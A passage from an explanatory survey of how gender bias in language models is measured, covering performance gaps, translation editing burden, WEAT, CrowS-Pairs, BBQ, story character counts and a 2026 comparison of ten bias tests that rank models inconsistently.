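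Taking the labels from past medical decisions might not help. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), another audit of gender bias in triage by language models, cites a study of heart attack patients under 50 in which women died in the hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age. It also cites a registry study of almost 600,000 admissions in which women received less intensive diagnosis and treatment than men of the same race. If doctors have undertreated women, a model that copies their decisions will look accurate because it matches the labels, but it will repeat the undertreatment.

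### When fairness requires treating groups differently

Wang and colleagues argue that equal treatment is sometimes the wrong standard. The US military draft applies only to men, for example, so a model that says it applies equally to women is mistaken. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups.

Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. They calculate two scores:

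difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where there should be none)

If a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of the others, it scores 600/1,000 = 0.60 on difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 on contextual awareness. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on difference awareness.

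Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness further. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither gender was.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value, and the triage case raises both. Whether IIH is more common in young women is a question of fact, but whether a doctor may treat a young woman's symptoms as less urgent for that reason is partly a question of value. Although their test does not cover medical decisions, their argument means that a difference in advice is not enough to prove unfairness, though it doesn't show that the models' advice was fair.

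The argument has much less force against Winogender and WinoBias, where the pronoun's gender has no bearing on the right answer.

### Measuring the work that mistakes cause

One way to connect a gap to harm is to measure the burden it puts on people who use the system. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, did this for Google Translate. They asked 88 people, most of them professional translators and the rest Italian high school students, to correct translations from English. Each participant had to correct some sentences to refer to women and others to refer to men. Every translation was corrected both ways, but never by the same person.

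The table shows the total time for 250 sentences and the number of sentences that needed any change.

| | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear from the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speakers referring to themselves | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender unclear | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 243 | 70 |
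| Spanish, gender unclear | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender unclear | 2 h 12 min | 0 h 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender unclear, students | 2 h 08 min | 0 h 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took 79 minutes longer, or about 19 seconds per sentence. At that rate, a woman translating a 20-sentence biography of herself would need about six extra minutes. The difference was smallest when the English sentence made the gender clear, but even then the feminine versions took 36 percent longer.

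In the other five rows, the English sentence does not reveal the person's gender, so a masculine translation isn't wrong in itself. A tester with only the English text would have no gold label and so could not calculate a performance gap. Anyone who needs the feminine version still has to do the extra work.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost in money for the three Italian samples that professionals corrected. If the translator charges by the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30, so the customer pays the difference. If the translator charges by the word, both cost €177.30, and the translator does the extra editing without extra pay. The exact difference depends on the price list, which raises the price at an editing score of 10. The feminine versions scored 10.92, and a score of 9.9 would have made the two prices equal.

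They describe the extra work as allocational harm, because women get worse service. Blodgett and colleagues classify differences in performance between groups as representational harm. The same gap can fit either category, so a reader learns more from "six more minutes per biography" than from the name of the category.

Differences in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, were a poor guide to the extra work. Savoldi and colleagues compared the difference in BLEU with the difference in editing for each sentence and found a correlation of −0.19, so BLEU accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in extra editing. The correlation with extra time was −0.18. However, BLEU is a rough measure for single sentences, and the study did not test the accuracy gap that WinoMT uses. The study also covered only one translation system. Its sentences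 all mentioned people's gender in the target language, so the extra time per page would be lower in most ordinary text.

### What would justify the name "gender bias"

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, approach the problem through measurement theory from the social sciences. Gender bias is what they call a construct, something people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that evidence and argument support using it for that construct. They list seven aspects of validity, which a tester could apply to a male–female gap like this:

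| Aspect | Question about the gap |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the result look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything the tester means by gender bias, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of gender bias? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also reflect something unrelated, such as harder sentences about women? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things outside the test, such as editing time? |
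| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded expectations about gender bias? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the score? |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some checks and badly on others. GAP's original ratio had a problem with discriminant validity because it made a program that guessed at random look biased. Winogender mostly avoids that problem by using matched sentences, but its content is narrow because it covers only people with occupations. Levelling down is a problem of consequential validity because it can occur when developers use the gap as a target. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which introduced a measure of gender bias in search rankings, evaluates its measure against Jacobs and Wallach's list, which shows that the checks are practical.

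Content validity is especially hard to establish because people disagree about what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in the US are to reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Researchers then proved that such a program generally cannot satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

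The same conflict can arise with gender. Suppose half of the men and a fifth of the women in a test are surgeons. Among both men and women, a system finds 80 percent of the surgeons and wrongly labels 10 percent of everyone else as surgeons. It satisfies equalized odds, but 89 percent of the men it labels as surgeons are surgeons, compared with 67 percent of the women. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between these standards is a choice between values, and that presenting the choice as mathematics hides it from the people it affects.

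Orgad and Belinkov defend performance gaps as more closely tied to harm than scores taken from inside the model. They write that a gap on a task can measure both allocational and representational harm, while an internal score can measure only representational harm, and only in some cases. The comparison is convincing for their example of a program that filters job applications, but weaker for pronoun tests, because misreading a test sentence about a plumber and a tenant doesn't deprive anyone of an interview. To call a gap on a pronoun test harmful, a tester would have to identify a product that depends on resolving pronouns and show how its mistakes affect the people who use it or appear in its output.

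## Checking the gap against other measures of gender bias

Testers can measure a performance gap only on tasks with agreed answers. When a chatbot makes up a story about a bear, there is no correct answer for whether the bear should be "he" or "she", so testers have to measure bias another way. Researchers have proposed many other measures, but these often rank the same systems differently by bias.

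### Performance, prediction and intrinsic measures

Besides performance measures, which need gold labels, and prediction measures, which don't, Orgad and Belinkov recognize a third class, intrinsic measures.

A tester can use the same WinoBias sentences to measure gender bias in three ways: by comparing accuracy on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, by counting how often a language model assigns the stereotypical version a higher probability, and by checking whether the model's internal representation of "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he".

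Orgad and Belinkov surveyed 36 papers, mostly on methods for reducing gender bias. About a third used only intrinsic measures. Nearly all the rest used three or fewer performance or prediction measures per task, usually without explaining the choice.

### Probabilities of paired sentences

CrowS-Pairs, a test from 2020, compares two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The woman cried at the meeting" and "The man cried at the meeting" (an invented pair). Neither sentence is wrong, so there is no performance gap to calculate. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, describe the scoring:

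1. Hide one of the shared words, such as "cried", and record the probability the model gives it in that position. Do the same for each of the other shared words.
2. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the sentence's score.
3. Count the pair as stereotyped if the stereotypical sentence has the higher score.

The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely, and 50 percent is ideal. The words that differ between the two sentences don't count towards the score, so a model does not look biased just because "man" is a more common word than "woman".

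This method can reveal a preference in a model that has not yet learned a particular task. But a tiny difference in probability counts as much as a huge one, and a model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and the opposite in the rest would get a perfect score of 50.

A better score can also hide a loss of factual knowledge. In Veloso and Schütze's experiment, switching off 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 68 to 47 percent, but also lowered that of the correct answer in factual cases from 91 to 80 percent.

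Felkner and colleagues tested whether the format of a bias test affects its results when the stereotypes stay the same. They took a set of sentence pairs about LGBTQ+ people, scored using sentence probabilities, and rewrote it as an entailment task, in which a model judges whether "They are overly sensitive" follows from "They are transgender". They compared the two formats on six models, each in its original form and after two kinds of retraining meant to reduce bias. The scores from one format accounted for at most 33 percent of the variation in scores from the other. After retraining on news, one version of BERT improved from 70.7 to 58.5 on sentence probabilities but worsened from 63.2 to 79.5 on entailment. The study did not cover stereotypes about women and men, but it shows that changing the format alone can change whether retraining appears to reduce bias or increase it.

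### Associations inside the model

The best-known intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from 2017. It uses word embeddings and cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. The tester chooses two sets of target words, such as career words X and family words Y, and two sets of gendered words, such as male words A and female words B. The association of a word w is

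s(w) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

and the WEAT score is

(average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose "programmer" and "engineer" have associations of 0.12 and 0.08, while "nurse" and "teacher" have −0.10 and −0.02. The averages are 0.10 and −0.06, and the standard deviation is about 0.10, so the score is about 1.6. A score of zero means neither set of target words is closer to the male words.

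WEAT was designed to show that embeddings contain the same associations that a psychological test finds in people. It can reveal an association before anyone has built a product with the embeddings, and it is useful for studying the texts they come from. But its results depend on the chosen word lists and on how common the words are, and a score of 1.6 doesn't show how many mistakes a system will make.

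*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested whether WEAT predicts such mistakes. The researchers made many versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings, some more biased than the originals and some less. They either removed up to 5 percent of the training text or moved word vectors closer together or farther apart after training. They then trained systems with each version and compared its WEAT score with the systems' gaps in precision and recall. The tasks were coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

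WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps on WinoBias when the system used word2vec, but none when it used fastText. It had no overall relationship with the gaps for English hate speech, and no positive correlation under any condition for hate speech against women in Spanish. Before any changes to the embeddings, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

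The coreference result suggests that the two measures agree better when they cover the same bias, since WinoBias and the WEAT lists both use words about careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) follows up by aligning the biases before comparing the measures.

Orgad and Belinkov found that the choice of text matters too. They used an intrinsic measure called compression, which shows how easily a second program can extract a person's gender from a model's representations. Compression accounted for 57 percent of the variation in one measure of bias in classifying biographies when they computed it on those biographies, but 2.5 percent when they computed it on WinoBias sentences. A low intrinsic score on one set of sentences is therefore weak evidence about bias on a different task.

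### Questions that invite a guess

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, 2022) describes people and asks a question that a stereotype would answer. If the description doesn't settle the matter, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score depends on which way the other answers lean:

score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 such questions, gives 8 answers that fit a stereotype and gives 2 that go against it. The formula gives 2 × 8/10 − 1 = 0.6. BBQ then multiplies this by the error rate, 0.10, so that a few wrong answers don't produce an extreme result. The final score is 0.06.

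BBQ can detect a model that makes assumptions about people without evidence. Winogender can't test this directly, because its sentences always contain enough information for an answer. But Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call evaluations like BBQ "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models*, objecting that hardly any real user would ask a model to guess whether a girl or a boy is better at math from so little information. Recent models have also learned to avoid such guesses. In a study by Guey and colleagues, all ten frontier models scored within 0.01 of zero on a version of BBQ, so the test could not distinguish between them.

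### Women and men in stories

Another approach is to let a model write freely and count its characters by gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal says a line such as "I must go to the river." They used seven animals, four destinations and several randomness settings, producing 23,800 stories. The prompt never gave the animal's gender, so they inferred it from the pronouns in the continuation.

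The researchers used a coreference program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal. A performance gap in the program could therefore bias the count. If it missed "she" more often than "he", the count of female characters would be too low. To check, the researchers labeled 200 stories by hand, and the program's average F1 was 0.95. They also reviewed the stories it had classed as neutral or without pronouns, since any story whose "she" was missed would have ended up there.

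The animal was female in only 513 stories and male in 9,673. In the rest, the animal was called "it" or had no pronoun, except in two stories that used "they". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| | Male | Female | Male minus female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 8.3 points | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 27.9% | 0.2% | 27.7 points | 0.8% |
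| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 30.5 points | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 37.4 points | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.7% | 1.7% | 61.0 points | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 63.4 points | 3% |
| People | 39.8% | 13.4% | 26.4 points | 25% |

Mistral has the second-smallest difference of the six models but by far the lowest share of females among gendered animals. It wrote only nine stories about a female animal, and the animal was a cat in all nine. Its difference is small because it usually didn't give the animal a gender.

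The people were 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who completed only the river story, so the fairer comparison is with the models' river stories alone. In those, 31.6 percent of the animals were male and 2.8 percent were female. The models wrote about male animals less often than people did, but people were nearly five times as likely to write about a female animal.

Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suggests in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. The study can't confirm this, because most of the models are proprietary and the researchers saw only their output.

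Counts don't show how a text describes people. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found that generated children's stories contained 55 percent more appearance-related attributes when the main character was a girl instead of a boy. Either kind of story could be a perfectly good answer to the request.

In languages with grammatical gender, a tester can also count masculine words that refer to people in general. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, found such words in about 28 percent of six models' French replies to general requests, and in about 79 percent when the request contained such a word. French grammar accepts this usage, so a grammar test would not count it as a mistake.

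The main difficulty with measuring bias in free text is deciding what an unbiased result would be. In stories about bears, for example, the standard could be that half the bears are female, that as many are female as in stories written by people, or that every bear is called "it". Each standard would give a different amount of bias for the same stories.

### What the formulas have in common

Many measures differ less than their names suggest. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found 26 measures of how a system's performance differs between groups. They showed that 22 of these follow one of three general forms:

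- A pairwise comparison averages the differences between every two groups.
- A background comparison sets each group against a reference, such as all the test cases together.
- A multi-group comparison turns all the groups' scores into one number, such as the range from best to worst.

A tester completes the form by choosing a score, such as accuracy or F1, and a way to compare scores, such as subtraction or division. The male–female accuracy gap and GAP's ratio are both pairwise comparisons, but the gap uses subtraction and the ratio uses division.

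Two measures with the same general form can disagree if one averages before comparing and the other compares before averaging. Group metrics average over each gender's cases first, so opposite gaps can cancel. Counterfactual metrics compare the versions of each sentence first, so opposite gaps don't cancel if the tester ignores their sign. Of the 16 group metrics that Czarnowska and colleagues classified, 13 use the system's final answers, while all six counterfactual metrics use probabilities. Researchers who switch from one type to the other therefore often change both the order of averaging and the kind of output they measure.

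### Standard tests and realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues examined whether standard tests predict bias in the kinds of text people ask models to write. They tested seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM) using the 40 occupations from WinoBias. The realistic tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a profile of an imaginary user with that occupation, and a reading exercise for English learners. For each combination of task and occupation, each Llama 2 model wrote 30 texts and each Flan-PaLM model wrote 64.

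They calculated three scores:

- The stereotype score is the share of texts that fit the occupation's stereotype minus the share that go against it.
- Skew is the share of texts about men minus the share about women.
- Neutrality is the same difference as skew, but without its sign in each occupation.

All three scores are averages over occupations. For the standard tests, the researchers used probabilities instead of counts. They compared the stereotype score with a model's probability of choosing the right person in WinoBias, and the other two scores with the probability of male and female words after phrases like "accountant is".

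Among the three Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter version scored as the least biased on all three standard tests. On the realistic tasks, it had the best neutrality only in the reading exercises, the best skew only in the bedtime stories, and never the best stereotype score. Choosing a model by the standard tests would therefore have been right in two of nine comparisons, while choosing at random would be right in three on average. The PaLM results were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories did not carry over to user profiles.

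With only seven models, the study can't rule out a weak relationship. Chance also raises Neutrality, as it does all absolute gaps, so a model that chose each character's gender by coin toss would still score about 0.14 with 30 texts per occupation. The researchers also dropped texts without gendered pronouns, which made up much of the output in the animal stories. Even so, the results give a tester no reason to use WinoBias scores to choose a model for writing stories.

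### Ten tests on ten models

The broadest comparison is the 2026 study by Guey and colleagues, who gave ten tests of occupational gender bias to the same ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They rebuilt each test from its published description, with 12 to 40 items per test and 268 in total. They converted the results to a common scale on which positive scores favor men or fit a stereotype and negative scores favor women.

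| Test | What the model does | Average size | Average direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imaginary person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Resolves a pronoun | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
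| Reference Letters | Writes a recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | None |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.04 | 0.00 | None |

The other two tests were BBQ and BiasAsker, which prompts models to compare groups directly. Models gave such neutral answers on both that the researchers left these tests out of the main analysis.

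Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight tests in the table detect bias, because the confidence interval for each test's average size excludes zero. This conclusion is too generous, because the average size ignores the sign of each model's score, so chance alone would put it above zero. The direction of the bias is better evidence. For the first five tests, the direction stayed the same in at least 95 percent of resamples of the items. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval, it was about as likely to reverse as to stay the same.

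To find out whether the tests rank the models alike, the researchers used Kendall's W. Each of m tests ranks n models from least to most biased, and the tester adds up each model's ranks. If the tests agree, some models have much higher totals than others. If they don't, the totals are similar. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Suppose three tests rank three models. If all three give the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If each model comes first once, second once and third once, every total is 6 and W is 0.

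The eight tests' rankings of nine models showed little agreement, with a W of 0.07. (Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make hiring choices, so it had no rank on that test.) Random rankings had an average W of 0.12, and 83 percent of them agreed at least as well as the real ones (p = 0.83). A W above 0.23 would have been significant, so the study rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

The same model can show little bias on one test and much more on another. WinoBias scores ranged from 0.00 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.83 for Mistral Large. But Claude scored 0.65 on Marked Personas, and Mistral scored 0.00 on hiring, the most balanced result of any model. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score on Marked Personas, at 0.16, but one of the strongest preferences for women in hiring, at −0.62.

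The results for socioeconomic status were similar, with a W of 0.10. When forced to choose, models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. For age, the tests did agree more than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). But only seven models had scores on every test, and the result was no longer significant when the researchers left out tests with little variation.

### Noisy tests or different biases

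The tests might disagree because each is too noisy to rank similar models, or because they measure different things. The reliability column helps distinguish between these explanations. The researchers split each test's items in half, checked whether the two halves produced similar rankings of the models, and adjusted the result for the full length of the test. A reliability of 1 means the halves agreed perfectly, and "None" means they tended to disagree.

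Noise alone could explain most of the disagreement between the tests. Even if two tests measured the same bias, their scores would correlate at only about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab, this is √(0.39 × 0.11), or 0.21.

Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, to create larger differences between models. Reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. But agreement between tests stayed at chance level, with a W of 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone. The weaker models scored as more biased overall on only two of the six tests in this comparison.

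The researchers take this as evidence, but not proof, that the tests measure different things. Most of the tests were still noisy, which weakens the control. With the new reliabilities, Marked Personas and BiasLab could reach a correlation of only about 0.40 even if they measured the same bias. The researchers also did not run the two most reliable tests, WinoBias and the hiring test, on the weaker models.

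The directions of the results are stronger evidence than the rankings. WinoBias leaned towards stereotypes in 98 percent of resamples, and the hiring test favored women in all of them. Random noise would not produce such consistent results in opposite directions. Resolving a pronoun and choosing a candidate therefore seem to reveal different behavior, regardless of why the rankings disagree.

The two tests may still be related. Across the nine models, those with lower WinoBias scores tended to favor women more in hiring, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 calculated from the published scores. Perhaps the same training that brings a model's WinoBias score close to zero pushes its hiring choices past zero, toward favoring women, but nine models are too few to confirm this. A tester who ignored the direction of the bias would call such a model less biased on one test and more biased on the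 other.

Some of the noise comes from the small size of the rebuilt tests. Guey and colleagues estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 248 items for Marked Personas and 1,000 for BiasLab, but only 38 for hiring. The original WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, so it should rank models much more consistently than the short version in this study. But the extra sentences would not make WinoBias a better guide to hiring. The study is also limited because the researchers did not check their rebuilt tests against the originals' published scores, and because they designed BiasLab and the hiring test themselves.

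### Choosing a combination

No measure can stand in for all the others, so the choice should follow from what the tester wants to know.

| Purpose | Main measure | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a translator, classifier or other product with right answers | Performance gap on the product's own task | Counts of masculine and feminine outputs where gender is unclear |
| Checking a tool that writes stories, letters or profiles | Counts and descriptions in texts from realistic requests | The share of texts that avoid gender |
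| Checking a system that chooses between people | Choices between matched candidates | Performance gap if the right choices are known, and the refusal rate |
| Testing a method for reducing bias | Performance gap before and after | Overall accuracy and a test of factual gender |
| Studying word embeddings or the texts behind them | WEAT with several word lists | A performance gap before making any claim about a product |

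When two measures disagree, a tester can find out why by changing one thing at a time. Orgad and Belinkov recommend applying either one measure to several datasets or several measures to one dataset. For example, if WinoBias and a set of bedtime stories give different results, the tester could calculate the male–female and stereotype gaps on WinoBias, then count male and female characters in stories about the same occupations.

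Ranking models requires the most evidence. A buyer who needs a model to summarize job applications should compare models on that task, using enough applications to detect differences between them. A general claim that one model is less biased than another would need several reliable tests that rank the models in the same order, but the ten tests in the 2026 study gave different rankings.
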